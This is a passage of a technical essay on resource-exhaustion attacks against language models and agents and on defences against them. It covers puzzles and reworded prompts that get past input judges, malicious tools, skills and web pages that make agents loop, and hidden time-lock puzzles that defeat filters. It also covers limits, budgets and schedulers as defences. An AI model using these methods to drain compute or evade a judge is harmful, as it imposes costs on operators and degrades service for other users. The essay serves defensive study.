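Here λ sets the weight of each classifier and τ is the threshold. The researchers tried many pairs of values for λ and τ on validation data, chose one that balanced missed attacks against false alarms, and kept it fixed for the final tests. On LLaDA, blocking every prompt that either classifier flagged refused 20.00% of XSTest prompts and let 3.74% of attacks succeed. The blend lowered these figures to 15.56% and 3.31%. On another model, Dream-7B, it stopped more attacks but refused slightly more XSTest prompts, so blending doesn't reliably reduce false alarms.

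A higher threshold can't remove false alarms that have very high scores. Lek and colleagues found that several guard models jump from low confidence to near certainty when a single suspicious phrase appears, and that some of their errors have a confidence above 90%. If a judge reacts to "until all pass" in the same way, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 will do little to help the developer who sends request C. The operator would have to change the judge's instructions or give it more information about the agent, then measure both rates again on requests not used to choose the changes.

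## Expensive requests that an input judge misses

Some expensive requests get past a judge at any threshold an operator could accept. The request may be a hard problem that reads like homework, or an attacker may have reworded it until the judge let it pass. Sometimes the request is harmless, but text that the agent later reads from a tool or web page causes the extra computation.

### Hard problems in plain language

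Liu and colleagues also tested their filter on their own puzzles and several other attacks, with the open model Qwen3-32B as the target. The filter combined a perplexity check with a GPT-4o judge that assessed whether a request seemed intended to cause excessive reasoning, and it flagged a request if either check did. A separate GPT-4o judge read only the first 2,000 tokens of the target's output, because waiting for the whole output would have been too late to prevent the excessive reasoning.

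| Prompts | Average tokens generated | Flagged from the request | Flagged from the early output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleQA (legitimate) | 1,394 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2024 (legitimate) | 12,662 | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| Engorgio | 199 | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| AutoDoS | 5,477 | 100.0% | 13.3% |
| Decoy problems | 2,556 | 10.0% | 2.0% |
| CatAttack | 5,034 | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| Puzzles from an untrained model, instant mode | 14,470 | 0.9% | 0.7% |
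| Puzzles from an untrained model, reasoning mode | 12,369 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| Liu and colleagues' trained puzzles | 19,698 | 0.2% | 1.3% |

Decoy-problem prompts put a demanding side problem into the material the model reads, and CatAttack adds short phrases that lengthen a model's reasoning. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote the "untrained" puzzles before Liu and colleagues trained it to write puzzles that take more compute to answer.

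The filter caught every Engorgio prompt but missed nearly all the puzzles, even though the target used only 199 tokens on each Engorgio prompt and 12,000 to 20,000 on each puzzle. If an operator received equal numbers of the seven kinds of attack, the filter would flag about 31% of the prompts. Those prompts would account for only about 11% of the tokens, assuming they used the average for their kind. An operator should therefore calculate recall by tokens as well as by prompts.

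Training made the puzzles take more compute to answer but did little to help them get past the filter, since about 98% or 99% of the puzzles generated without it already did. It rewarded predicted reasoning length and variety and kept the text natural, but it didn't reward passing a judge.

The 0.2% figure is less precise than it looks. It makes sense only as one flag in 450, counting the three runs of each of the 150 trained puzzles separately. If the filter flagged one puzzle out of 150, its recall is 0.7%, with a 95% upper bound of about 3%, which is still very low.

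### Why wording and cost don't separate them

This is partly because the judge's instructions counted puzzles as normal requests. A judge that followed them would pass a puzzle, just as request D gets past the questions about stopping. With different instructions, the judge might have caught more of the expensive requests, but it would probably also have flagged some of the AIME problems.

The judge also had to look for signs of intent, and a lone puzzle contains almost none.

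Asking the judge to estimate token use instead wouldn't solve the problem, even if its estimates were perfect. The trained puzzles averaged 19,698 tokens, only about 1.6 times the AIME problems' average of 12,662, and one set of untrained puzzles averaged slightly fewer than the AIME problems. A limit between those two averages would catch many of the trained puzzles, but it would probably also catch the harder AIME problems, since individual problems vary in length.

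Reading the start of the output didn't help either. The output judge flagged 1.3% of replies to the trained puzzles and 1.1% of replies to AIME problems (1 of 90). The first 2,000 tokens are about a tenth of an average reply to a trained puzzle. At that point, the target is working through a problem whether the prompt is a trained puzzle or an AIME problem.

A judge given a description of the service could also check whether a request fits the service's purpose. It could then reject an olympiad problem or a logic puzzle sent to a furniture shop's help page. This check gives no reason to reject the same requests on a tutoring or research service.

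The experiment has other limits. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is far weaker than the judges an operator could use now. Qwen3-32B was the only target in this test, and Liu and colleagues designed the attack that did best. A newer judge may well estimate more accurately how long a puzzle takes to solve. But that estimate wouldn't show whether the user wants the answer, and on this evidence the judge needs that information too.

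### Attackers who adapt to the judge

A fixed test set measures recall on prompts written before their writers saw the judge's verdicts. But an attacker can try a prompt, see whether the service blocks it, and reword it. The prompts the attacker then sends in quantity are the ones that get past the judge, so the judge's average performance over all possible wordings matters much less.

Suppose a judge catches 95% of the prompts in a test set, and an attacker's rewordings each have an independent 5% chance of getting through. The chance that at least one of k rewordings passes is:

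1 − 0.95ᵏ

If a judge has 95% recall and each rewording of an expensive request is an independent attempt, an attacker has a 51% chance of getting at least one past the judge in 14 attempts and a 90% chance in 45. If the judge always gives the same text the same verdict, the attacker can then send the successful version repeatedly, and recall on that traffic is zero. Real rewordings aren't independent, so the attacker might need more attempts or fewer, and 95% recall on a fixed set doesn't show which.

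SHIELD stores known attacks, which stops exact repeats, but it's less clear how well its similarity threshold of 0.6 works against an attacker who varies the text. Liu and colleagues rewarded variety during training, and at the strongest setting the average similarity within a group of puzzles was 0.45 and 0.47 for the two longer versions and 0.69 for the shortest. The two studies may not measure similarity on comparable scales, and SHIELD needs only one close match, not a high average. Still, SHIELD might miss a new puzzle even with a few others from the same group in its database.

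The closest evidence on 2026 judges comes from *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026), which built adaptation into its method. *OverServe* attacked agents that do office work inside business software. Each attack pairs a small tool with a sentence added to an ordinary request. A language model wrote both parts and another model call reviewed them, using either GPT-5.6 Sol or GLM-5.3-Flash. The main procedure kept a pair as a candidate only if the reviewer scored the full request at least 0.7 out of 1 for harmlessness and the tool at least 0.8.

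Because of this selection, we can't use the scores to estimate what share of such prompts a current judge would catch. They do show that some prompts greatly increase an agent's work even though a current model rates them as ordinary business. The scores also depend on the reviewer's instructions, which were to accept normal goals and flag explicit orders to keep repeating. The added sentences stated normal goals.

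An operator can measure how much adaptation helps attackers by giving testers access to the judge's verdicts and a fixed number of attempts. The operator can then calculate the share of resource-intensive tasks that the testers get past the judge within, say, 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The testers should also confirm that each accepted prompt is still resource-intensive, because rewording can make a prompt harmless as well as acceptable to the judge.

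### A proof that some models cannot be filtered

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no filter can stop every attack on some models. Their paper is about harmful content, such as instructions for building a bomb.

The proof concerns a filter that uses less compute than the model and has no access to the model's internals when it checks a prompt. Its designers may send the model as many test prompts as they like beforehand. The filter must also accept nearly all harmless prompts, because otherwise it could succeed by rejecting everything.

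Informally, the main theorem starts with any source of innocent prompts that has enough variety. It states that there are a model and a source of attack prompts such that:

- the attack prompts can make the model produce harmful output;
- producing an attack prompt takes about as long as producing an innocent one;
- no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

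The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to open. The standard example hides a message behind the number

a^(2ᵗ) mod N

where N is the product of two large secret primes and "mod N" means the remainder after division by N. Without the primes, the best known method is to start with a and square it t times, taking the remainder each time. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra processors don't help. The person who made the puzzle knows the primes and can use a shortcut. Nobody has proved that solvers have no shortcut of their own, which is why the theorem depends on an assumption.

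A language model writes by choosing at random among plausible next tokens. In the proof, the attacker hides a puzzle in ordinary text by using the puzzle's digits, instead of random numbers, to make these choices. The result reads like an innocent prompt, and a filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish its digits from random ones. The specially built model recovers the digits from the text, solves the puzzle and follows the instruction inside.

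Two further theorems cover more powerful filters, including ones that take longer to run than the model, as long as their running time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. These theorems require the model to cooperate with the attacker, either by sharing a secret key or by having a public key that the attacker uses. Another result covers filters that edit a prompt instead of rejecting it.

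Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their main theorem may behave in a contrived way, but argue that weaknesses that look artificial have led to real attacks before, such as the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. That is a fair reason to take the result seriously. But they prove only that such models exist, and don't estimate how often a filter fails on a model that nobody built to decode hidden messages. The filter's failure on Liu and colleagues' puzzles can be explained without cryptography.

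The theorem also doesn't cover filters that can read the target's internal state, such as the predictor that Liu and colleagues trained.

Ball and colleagues don't discuss exhaustion prompts, so extending the theorem to them is an inference. The argument seems to hold if the hidden instruction asks for a huge amount of work instead of harmful text. The requirement that the filter use less computation than the model fits this case even better, since a filter that uses as much as the model saves the operator no computation. However, the model can't know in advance which prompts hide an instruction, so it would have to spend time looking for a puzzle in every prompt. The hidden task would need to take far more computation than solving the puzzle to stand out.

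Software can also stop an expensive run after a set number of tokens without understanding the prompt, but no method that simple can stop a model from writing a harmful sentence.

### Costs that come from tools and skills

An agent's resource use also depends on what it reads after it starts work. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for describing and calling tools. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, the attacker controls one MCP server and can't change the user's request, the agent or the model. The server makes the agent go through a long series of verbose calls before returning the normal result.

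The researchers tested this on a simulated agent with six models, using 464 queries from two collections of tool-use tasks. Output tokens per query rose 65-fold to 658-fold, and the attacked runs typically generated 57,000 to 90,000 tokens. Depending on the model and collection, 76% to 96% of the queries ended with the long series of calls and a correct answer. Without the attack, the models answered 84% to 100% correctly. Other work on the same machines slowed by about half.

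A user who checks only the final answer would usually notice nothing but the delay. Perplexity filtering did not detect the attack, even when the filter read the tool's response as well as the query, because the attacked text scored between 11 and 15, well below the baselines of 39 to 94 from harmless tool descriptions. The safety judges and a prompt that asked the model to monitor itself each flagged less than 3% of the attacked runs, although they frequently flagged an older attack that inserts unrelated problems.

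The simulation used single-tool tasks and fixed tool results. In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar attack in a real installation of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that users extend with "skills". Skills are packages of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that people can publish for anyone to install. Their malicious skill required several rounds of pointless verification before it released the answer.

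| Model | Input tokens, normal request | Input tokens, three attack settings | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | 57,363 to 218,697 | 4.30 to 16.40 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | 147,991 to 154,844 | 2.74 to 2.87 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 | 229,354 to 310,394 | 3.79 to 5.12 times |

The agent returned the expected result in eight of the nine combinations of model and setting. The exception was Claude at the highest setting, which used the most tokens of any combination. At list prices, the largest increase in the cost of a request was from about 2 cents to 29 cents for Gemini, and from 19 cents to just over a dollar for Claude. These are upper estimates because they leave out discounts for stored text.

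The factors of 16 and 658 are not directly comparable because the two studies count different tokens. *Beyond Max Tokens* counts output tokens, starting from as few as 87 per query. The main figures from Dong and colleagues count input tokens, and a real agent uses thousands of those on any request because it re-reads its standing instructions and list of skills at every step. Gemini's increase of about 205,000 input tokens is large in absolute terms, even though it generated only about 1,000 more output tokens.

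The models also limited the attack's effect to some extent without detecting it. The skill was designed to make them write out long lists of numbers, but DeepSeek soon wrote a script to do this instead. Its token use then hardly changed when the lists got longer. The extra rounds still used tokens, because every tool result stayed in the conversation.

### Costs that come from web pages

A tool or skill has to be installed before it can do damage, but an agent may open a web page that nobody has checked. In *OTora*, Li, Mu and colleagues (2026) tested an attack on agents for shopping, email and operating-system tasks. The attack first leads the agent to a page the attacker controls. The page contains a demanding problem and text that encourages long reasoning in later steps. Because the agent re-reads its history before each action, one visit can slow the rest of the task.

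After reaching the page, the agents used 5.1 to 10.8 times as many reasoning tokens, depending on the agent and model, and still completed 91% to 96% of their tasks correctly. On the shopping tasks, GPT-3.5-Turbo's average time rose from 18 to 170 seconds.

These figures leave out the runs in which the agent never reached the page. The attackers led the agent to the page in 39% to 58% of attempts with ordinary access to the model, and in 89% to 95% with full access to its internals. The page's content then took effect in 73% to 92% of cases. Li and colleagues suggest multiplying the two rates to estimate overall success, which gives about 48% for GPT-3.5-Turbo on shopping tasks when the lure is in material the agent reads. The models are old, and newer ones may be harder to mislead or may recognise that the problem is irrelevant.

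Li and colleagues doubt that filtering fetched text would solve the problem, because the attack text fits the task and legitimate pages can also be long and difficult. For example, an agent comparing insurance policies may need to read pages that require careful reasoning.

### One request, two very different costs

The attack by Yu and colleagues changes the user's request only by adding a sentence that an honest administrator might write. In one case, the agent had to create a team channel and post a message. The attacker added a sentence telling it to start updating the staff directory and to confirm that the update had finished before stopping. The attacker had also supplied a tool that accurately reported how many directory updates were still waiting.

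The agent made five tool calls when no updates were waiting, one of them to check the status. When updates remained waiting, it made 42 calls, 8.40 times as many, and 38 of them were status checks. It created the channel and posted the message in all four runs, two with updates waiting and two without, so every task check passed.

The factor of 8.40 reflects the turn limit in the agent's settings more than the attack, because both attacked runs ended only when they reached the cap of 40. With a cap of 200, the agent went from five calls to 200 on the same kind of task. Sonnet 5, one of the stronger models tested, went from five calls to 26 and stopped without reaching the cap.

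Controls on the channel task show what the extra work depends on. The target was Qwen3.8-27B, capped at 40 turns, and the table gives medians.

| Request | Directory and tool | All calls | Status checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| original task only | updates keep arriving | 4 | 0 |
| with the added sentence | no new updates | 5 | 1 |
| with the added sentence | ten updates, then no more | 37 | 33 |
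| with the added sentence | updates keep arriving | 40 | 36 |
| with the added sentence | tool counts only updates known at the first check | 22 | 18 |
| with the added sentence | tool removed | 7 | 0 |

The last five rows have the same request text, but the number of calls ranges from five to 40, depending on the state of the directory. The text doesn't describe that state, so a judge that reads only the text has to give the same verdict in all five cases, even though the request takes few calls in two of them.

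A judge using the four questions about repetition would probably classify this request as "lacks an exit". The request has a success test, since the tool reports when the work is finished, but it has no instruction for what to do if the work never finishes. The number of waiting updates isn't a ranking function, because new updates can raise it. This judge might therefore have flagged a request that Yu and colleagues' reviewer rated as acceptable. The request in the 42-call case scored exactly 0.70, so a slightly stricter threshold would also have rejected it. Either change would also flag requests from honest administrators who want to know that a job has finished, and they are likely to far outnumber attackers.

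The fifth row suggests changing the tool instead. If the tool doesn't add to its list of updates after the first check, the number left can only fall. With this change, the agent stopped normally after 22 calls, while newer updates were still waiting. That is also closer to what the user probably meant.

Yu and colleagues simulated the waiting updates and chose which tasks to report, so their figures don't show how often this would happen in a real company. The growth in cost is also uncertain. In a comparison covering two models and two tasks, total tokens rose by a median factor of 8.70, but the estimated factor is 1.62 if re-read text is counted only once. If a provider charges little for stored text, the operator's bill would rise by a factor between the two.

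This failure can happen without an attacker. Qwen also ran to its 40-turn limit when the tool reported "pending" every time, as a broken status page might.

### What a filter on the first message can catch

| Study | Source of the extra work | Growth | Task success under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Beyond Max Tokens* | tool server | output tokens, 65 to 658 times | 76% to 96% |
| Dong and colleagues | installed skill | input tokens, 2.74 to 16.40 times | 8 of 9 combinations |
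| Li and colleagues | web page | reasoning tokens, 5.1 to 10.8 times | 91% to 96%, once the agent reached the page |
| Yu and colleagues, the channel case | status tool and an added sentence | tool calls, 8.40 times | all checks passed |

When the attacker controls only a tool or skill, the user's request is a normal one. A filter that reads only the request therefore flags attacked runs as often as normal ones, so its recall equals its false positive rate. This is true however good the judge model is. If it wrongly flags 1% of normal requests, it also catches 1% of these attacks.

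This puts a ceiling on overall recall. If a share s of expensive runs get their cost from outside the request, and the judge has recall r on the rest and a false positive rate f, then:

overall recall = (1 − s) × r + s × f

As a made-up example, if 40% of expensive requests (s) become expensive only because of tool outputs or web pages the judge doesn't see, and the judge catches 95% of the others (r) and flags 1% of ordinary-looking prompts (f), its overall recall is about 57%. An operator who tests the judge only on prompts that ask for the expensive work directly would report 95%. The real value of s depends on how many outside tools and pages the agent uses, and it is zero for a chatbot that uses neither.

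Besides the first message, an operator can apply a judge to inputs such as a tool's description before anyone installs it, fetched pages, or the record of a run in progress. Tool checks did poorly when Yu and colleagues ran 22 of their tools through nine of them, including a language model's review. Six checks flagged none of the tools, and the most sensitive flagged six tools. Many of these checks look for malicious code or misleading descriptions, and the tools had neither, because they reported the true status and finished every call.

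The low detection rates in *Beyond Max Tokens* have a similar explanation, since the safety judges checked for unsafe content. A more relevant test is whether the last ten calls brought the task closer to completion, which a judge could assess from the record of the run. In the 42-call case, the judge would find that the channel and message already existed and that the agent was only checking the directory.

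Reviewing the parts together should also help. The status tool and the request to wait for the directory each look harmless alone. A judge that receives both, and the information that staff change the directory all day, has enough to detect that the agent may never get the answer it is waiting for.

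## Acting on the verdict: limits, questions to the user and the judge's own cost

SHIELD rejects every request that one of its checks flags, but an operator can instead ask the user for a limit, add one, run the request on a smaller budget, or monitor it as it runs. Most of these responses save nearly as many resources on an exhaustion prompt as blocking does, and they inconvenience legitimate users far less.

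### Five responses to a flag

The table applies each response to requests A and C, with the same made-up token figures as before.

| Response | Request A, if the certificate is not online | Request C | Cost of a false alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block | no search runs | the developer has to reword and resend | a lost or delayed job |
| Ask for a limit | the answer "five searches" turns it into request B | the developer answers "ten rounds" | one short reply |
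| Add a default limit | the agent stops after five searches and reports | the agent stops after ten rounds and reports | nothing, unless the job needs more |
| Smaller budget cap | an 80,000-token cap stops it after ten calls | the cap may stop it halfway through an edit | nothing, unless the job needs more |
| Run and watch | a check after ten calls finds no progress | a check finds fewer failing tests and lets it continue | the checks |

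Asking works best when the question is specific, such as "How many searches should I try before I report back?" A scheduled job has no user present to answer, so it needs a default limit. An attacker can also answer "10,000", so the operator's maximum has to apply whatever the user says. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a study of tools that run up an agent's bill, likewise recommends letting users tighten the limits they inherit but not loosen them.

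With a default limit, the agent doesn't have to interrupt the user with a question before it starts, but it should tell the user if the limit made it stop. Otherwise, someone who asked for every trial of a drug could mistake the first 200 papers for a complete search.

A limit written into the instructions lets the agent finish its current step and report what it tried. A budget cap enforces the limit even if the model doesn't follow the instructions, but it may stop the agent with a program half repaired. An operator can use both, with the cap set somewhat above the written limit.

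None of this helps much with request D. A cap that stops the model in the middle of a puzzle saves the operator tokens but leaves the user without an answer.

### When a judge pays for itself

A judge costs something on every request and saves something only when it catches an exhaustion prompt. Let p be the share of requests that are attacks, r the judge's recall and E the number of tokens saved per attack caught. The average saving per request is p × r × E. Against this, the operator pays J for the judge on every request, plus H for each false alarm, and false alarms make up a share (1 − p) × f of all requests, where f is the false positive rate. The judge pays for itself if:

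p × r × E > J + (1 − p) × f × H

All costs are in target-model tokens, so the operator has to convert the judge's tokens at their relative price. If a judge processes 600 tokens and each costs a fortieth as much as a target-model token, J is 15.

Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attack, the judge catches 90% of attacks, and each catch saves 18,000 tokens, roughly what one of Liu and colleagues' puzzles uses. The filter then saves an average of 16.2 tokens per request, or 1.2 after subtracting the 15 that the judge uses. If the false positive rate is 1%, the filter breaks even only if H, the loss from each false positive, is at most about 120 tokens.

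If recall is 0.2%, the rate at which the GPT-4o filter flagged those puzzles, the judge saves 0.036 tokens per request and uses over 400 times as many. Even with no false alarms, it would save as many tokens as it uses only if about 42% of all requests were attacks.

The saving can be much larger for an agent. If a default limit stops request A after six calls instead of fifty, E is about 1.31 million tokens. The table shows the highest H at which the judge still produces a net saving, with p at 0.1%, r at 90% and J at 15.

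| Situation | False positive rate | Saving per request | Highest H |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| puzzle sent to a chatbot | 1% | 16.2 | 120 |
| puzzle sent to a chatbot | 0.1% | 16.2 | 1,200 |
| request A, otherwise running for 50 calls | 1% | 1,180 | 117,000 |
| request A, otherwise running for 50 calls | 20% | 1,180 | 5,800 |
| request A, on an agent already capped at 20 calls | 1% | 186 | 17,000 |

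The last row shows that a judge helps less when the agent already has a sensible cap. The table includes the 20% row because a judge that flags every request with no exit condition will flag a lot of ordinary work.

H includes the cost of the user's time. If a million target-model tokens cost $10 and a user's time is worth $20 an hour, ten seconds spent answering a question costs as much as about 5,600 tokens, and five minutes spent rewording a blocked request costs as much as about 167,000. A default limit costs less than either. If one legitimate job in 20 reaches the limit, and the user then spends ten seconds telling the agent to continue while the model re-reads 12,000 tokens of context, the average cost per false alarm is equivalent to about 900 tokens.

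On these figures, blocking isn't worthwhile in any row of the table. Asking is worthwhile in all three agent rows, though only barely at a false positive rate of 20%. Adding a default limit is easily worthwhile there. For the chatbot, even a default limit would be worthwhile only at the lower false positive rate, and only if it left the model enough room for legitimate problems.

The formula leaves out the delay that a judge adds to every legitimate request, which is over 1.5 seconds for SHIELD. It also leaves out the harm to other users when a server is overloaded, and avoiding that harm makes each saved token worth more than its price. And r has to be the recall on live traffic, which may fall once attackers adapt.

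### What output caps achieve

A cap on output length limits the damage from any request, including those a judge would miss. Liu and colleagues ran their server simulation again with caps below 32,000 tokens, still using factual questions as the legitimate traffic. The table compares the results with no attack and with one request in ten being malicious.

| Output cap in tokens | Legitimate replies per minute, no attack | Under attack | Fall | Attackers' share of computing time |
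| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4,000 | 9.65 | 6.90 | 28.5% | 27.4% |
| 8,000 | 8.69 | 5.73 | 34.1% | 43.0% |
| 16,000 | 7.89 | 4.36 | 44.7% | 57.2% |
| 32,000 | 8.52 | 4.28 | 49.8% | 64.3% |

A malicious request took about 16 times as long as a legitimate one under the highest cap and 3.4 times as long under the lowest, according to the formula for shares of computing time. About ten percentage points of each fall come from the setup, because malicious requests replaced a tenth of the legitimate ones. The no-attack column also contains some noise, since the server was faster with a cap of 32,000 than with 16,000, and raising the cap shouldn't speed it up.

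The simulation makes low caps look better than they are, because factual questions rarely need 4,000 tokens. Answers to AIME problems averaged more than 9,000 tokens on seven of the ten models that Liu and colleagues tested. A 4,000-token cap would cut off many of those answers and waste the tokens already generated. Liu and colleagues say that providers therefore often set caps of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, where the attack does the most harm.

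Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic about output caps in *ThinkTrap*, a study of prompts that make models generate almost endlessly. They sent ten attack prompts a minute to a small model running on four consumer graphics cards. A cap of 1,024 tokens hardly helped, and a cap of 256 still let the service slow down. Only a cap of 128 kept it stable, but that is too short for most useful answers.

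But the result depends heavily on the hardware. Ten requests a minute at 256 tokens each come to about 43 tokens a second, so a server that slows down at this rate would also slow down if ten honest users a minute each asked for a few paragraphs. An operator with more capacity could set a higher cap. The most output an account can request per minute is its allowed number of requests times the cap. At ten requests a minute and 32,000 tokens each, that is 320,000 tokens a minute, so a rate limit alone is weak protection.

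### Budgets that grow with progress

A fixed cap applies equally to the tenth useful repair in request C and the tenth failed search in request A. *Persistent Billable State* tests limits that distinguish between them. Software outside the model applies these limits before each model call, based on prompt size, prompt growth since the last call, the number of tool calls and total spending.

Fixed limits, at all three levels of strictness, stopped every run in recordings of 41 attacks in which a malicious tool kept the agent making calls. Recorded attacks can't adapt to a limit, so the researchers also constructed seven sequences to test particular limits, most of them designed to avoid the check on growth. With all the limits on, the most expensive sequence cost $0.105 before a limit stopped it.

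Fixed limits disrupted legitimate work much more. The middle level allowed five consecutive turns of tool use, and it interrupted all 60 test runs of ordinary workflows with 8 to 12 steps. When the researchers made the turn limit depend on whether the stored context was growing abnormally, it interrupted none of these workflows.

The researchers also tried a spending limit that rises with progress. The agent starts with $0.10, and the software raises the limit to $0.13 and then $0.16 only after verifying that the agent reached a milestone. Claims of progress from the model or a tool don't raise the limit. They ran 24 workflows under each policy, with the other limits switched off.

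| Spending policy | Completed correctly | Interrupted before completion | Average cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| fixed at $0.10 | 13 of 24 | 9 of 24 | $0.099 |
| rising with verified progress | 22 of 24 | 0 of 24 | $0.113 |

The comparison doesn't separate the value of checking progress from the value of a larger budget, because no run had a flat limit of $0.16. Just as many workflows might have finished under that limit, but an attack that makes no progress could also have spent 60% more.

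This method could distinguish requests A and C, which got the same answers to all four questions about stopping. For request C, the software can count each new lowest number of failing tests as a milestone. If the count goes 7, 4, 5, 2, 3, the agent gets more budget at 4 and at 2. Request A has no milestone until the agent finds the certificate, so the agent gets only the starting budget. A judge doesn't have to guess whether the work is plausible in either case. An attacker could still supply tests that start passing one at a time, so the total budget needs a maximum.

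### Sharing the server without judging intent

An operator can also protect other users by changing the order in which a server processes requests. Li and colleagues tested a scheduler that gives each request a fixed allowance, for example 1,024 tokens. When a request uses up its allowance, the scheduler saves its state and sends it to the back of the queue.

If the server handles one request at a time, a short question that arrives behind an attack then waits for at most 1,024 tokens instead of perhaps 32,000. With 20 attack requests in the queue, the question may wait for 20,480. This fits their results on a server running a 70-billion-parameter model. The scheduler withstood a single attacker sending ten prompts a minute, but it slowed down long legitimate answers. They expect it to remain vulnerable to several attackers at once.

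Another defense stopped any output that kept repeating the same sequences of four tokens. The service still collapsed after several tens of attack prompts, because the long outputs repeated ideas more than exact wording. Checking every output also slowed the server from the start.

*PD3F*, the defence by Zhang and colleagues, adjusts the treatment of each user according to past requests. After a request finishes, the software compares the resources it used with those used by earlier legitimate requests. Normal requests raise the user's score and abnormally heavy ones lower it. Users with high scores go first, and a low score also reduces the user's output limit:

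limit = minimum + (score / starting score) × (maximum − minimum)

The lowest limit is twice the average output length. If the average is 500 tokens and the highest limit is 16,000, a user whose score has fallen by half gets a limit of 8,500. Once an answer passes the user's limit, the software makes the end marker increasingly probable instead of cutting the answer off at once.

In most scenarios tested with ten simultaneous users, *PD3F* processed more than four times as many legitimate requests under attack as a first-come, first-served queue. Without an attack, legitimate throughput on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model was 40% lower with *PD3F* than with the simple queue (0.38 compared with 0.63). The paper calls the methods comparable, which is fair for the other five models, where *PD3F* ranged from 5% slower to 24% faster. An operator should measure this loss in throughput before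 leaving such a system on permanently.

This kind of throttling can't prevent a user's first expensive request. New users start with a full score, so an attacker with 100 accounts gets 100 full-length answers before the penalties take effect. A mathematician who sends only hard problems may also lose priority, though this is milder than a block and the score recovers over time.

Predicting the output length before generation would let an operator act on the first request too. The scheduler could put requests with long predicted outputs in a separate queue, so that they delay each other instead of short requests. A user with a genuine olympiad problem would wait longer but still get an answer.

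Liu and colleagues trained a small network whose predictions had a correlation of 0.75 with the actual lengths on its training data, but only 0.56 on new puzzles and on a different model. At 0.56, the predictions account for about 31% of the variation in length. The network takes about 0.2 milliseconds and uses a state that the target model computes anyway, so J would be close to zero.

Liu and colleagues built the predictor to train their attack and didn't test it as a defence. They measured it on generated puzzles, not on ordinary traffic, and left out every answer that reached the limit of 16,384 tokens. Those are the answers an operator most needs to predict, so its accuracy in deployment could be quite different.

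### Checking the agent's code once

Some endless loops come from the agent's own program, so a judge that reads the user's request can't find them. Hou and colleagues' code scanner, IAL-Scan, looks for these loops before the agent runs, by tracing the paths that lead the program back to the same model or tool call.

The researchers scanned 6,549 public projects. The tool's fixed rules found 340 candidates, and a language model that read the relevant code reduced these to 74 reports. Manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. The model removed 266 false alarms without losing any confirmed failure, a good result for a judge given a narrow question and the right evidence.

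| Type of unlimited loop | Confirmed failures |
| --- | --- |
| retrying after an error | 17 |
| repeated tool calls | 16 |
| conversations between agents | 14 |
| cycles in a workflow | 9 |
| messages that re-enter the system | 7 |
| other feedback between agents | 5 |

The LiteRAG project's program requests a plan from a model and retries whenever it can't parse the reply, with no limit on attempts. A virtual assistant published by NVIDIA adds a corrective message and retries whenever the model returns an empty answer. An innocent question could trigger either loop if the model kept returning bad output.

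Only about 0.7% of the projects had a confirmed failure, but the true share may be higher because nobody knows how many failures the tool missed. The reviewers confirmed the failures by reading code, which shows that a loop has no reliable limit but not how often it fails to stop in practice.

The scan took an average of 31 seconds and 4,200 language-model tokens per project across the 264 projects that had candidates. An operator runs it when the code changes, whereas a judge must run on every request. But by design, the scan does not cover exhaustion prompts or loops whose lack of progress depends on meaning. An agent with a limit of 50 calls would pass the scan, and request A could still use all 50.

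### When the judge itself runs too long

A judge that reasons before answering is a language model reading text from an attacker, so the attacker can try to make it run for a long time too. Sivaroopan and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in SHIELD. A judge can also run for a long time by accident, for example if it starts solving a puzzle when it only has to estimate how long the puzzle takes.

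If the judge costs as much per token as the target model and generates 18,000 tokens before it flags a puzzle, the operator saves nothing by blocking the puzzle. At a fortieth of the price, the verdict costs as much as 450 target-model tokens. That is affordable for one request, but other requests still have to wait while the judge generates its 18,000 tokens.

Sivaroopan and colleagues propose running the judge separately from the target and giving it a tight token budget. Capping the judge is easier than capping the target, because users never see the judge's output and a verdict in fixed fields is short. If the judge's output tokens cost a fortieth as much as the target's, a 1,000-token cap would limit the cost of the judge's output to that of 25 target-model tokens.

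The operator needs a rule for requests on which the judge reaches its cap without giving a verdict. If the filter lets them through, an attacker can get past it just by exhausting the judge, and recall on those prompts is zero. If the filter refuses them, it will probably turn away some long or complicated legitimate requests. For example, if the judge wrongly flags 1% of legitimate requests and fails to finish on another 1%, refusing the unfinished ones would double the number of false positives.

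SHIELD proposes flagging an unfinished request as suspicious and storing it for later inspection. A person should check the request before the similarity search uses it, as with the prompts that SHIELD stores after a miss.

When the judge doesn't finish its verdict, a better default for most services is to run the request with a default limit and a smaller budget cap. An attacker who exhausts the judge then gains only a small budget, and most legitimate users still get their answer. Refusal makes more sense when the server is already overloaded or when even a capped run would use too many resources. The operator should also count unfinished verdicts separately, since a sudden rise may mean someone is attacking the judge.
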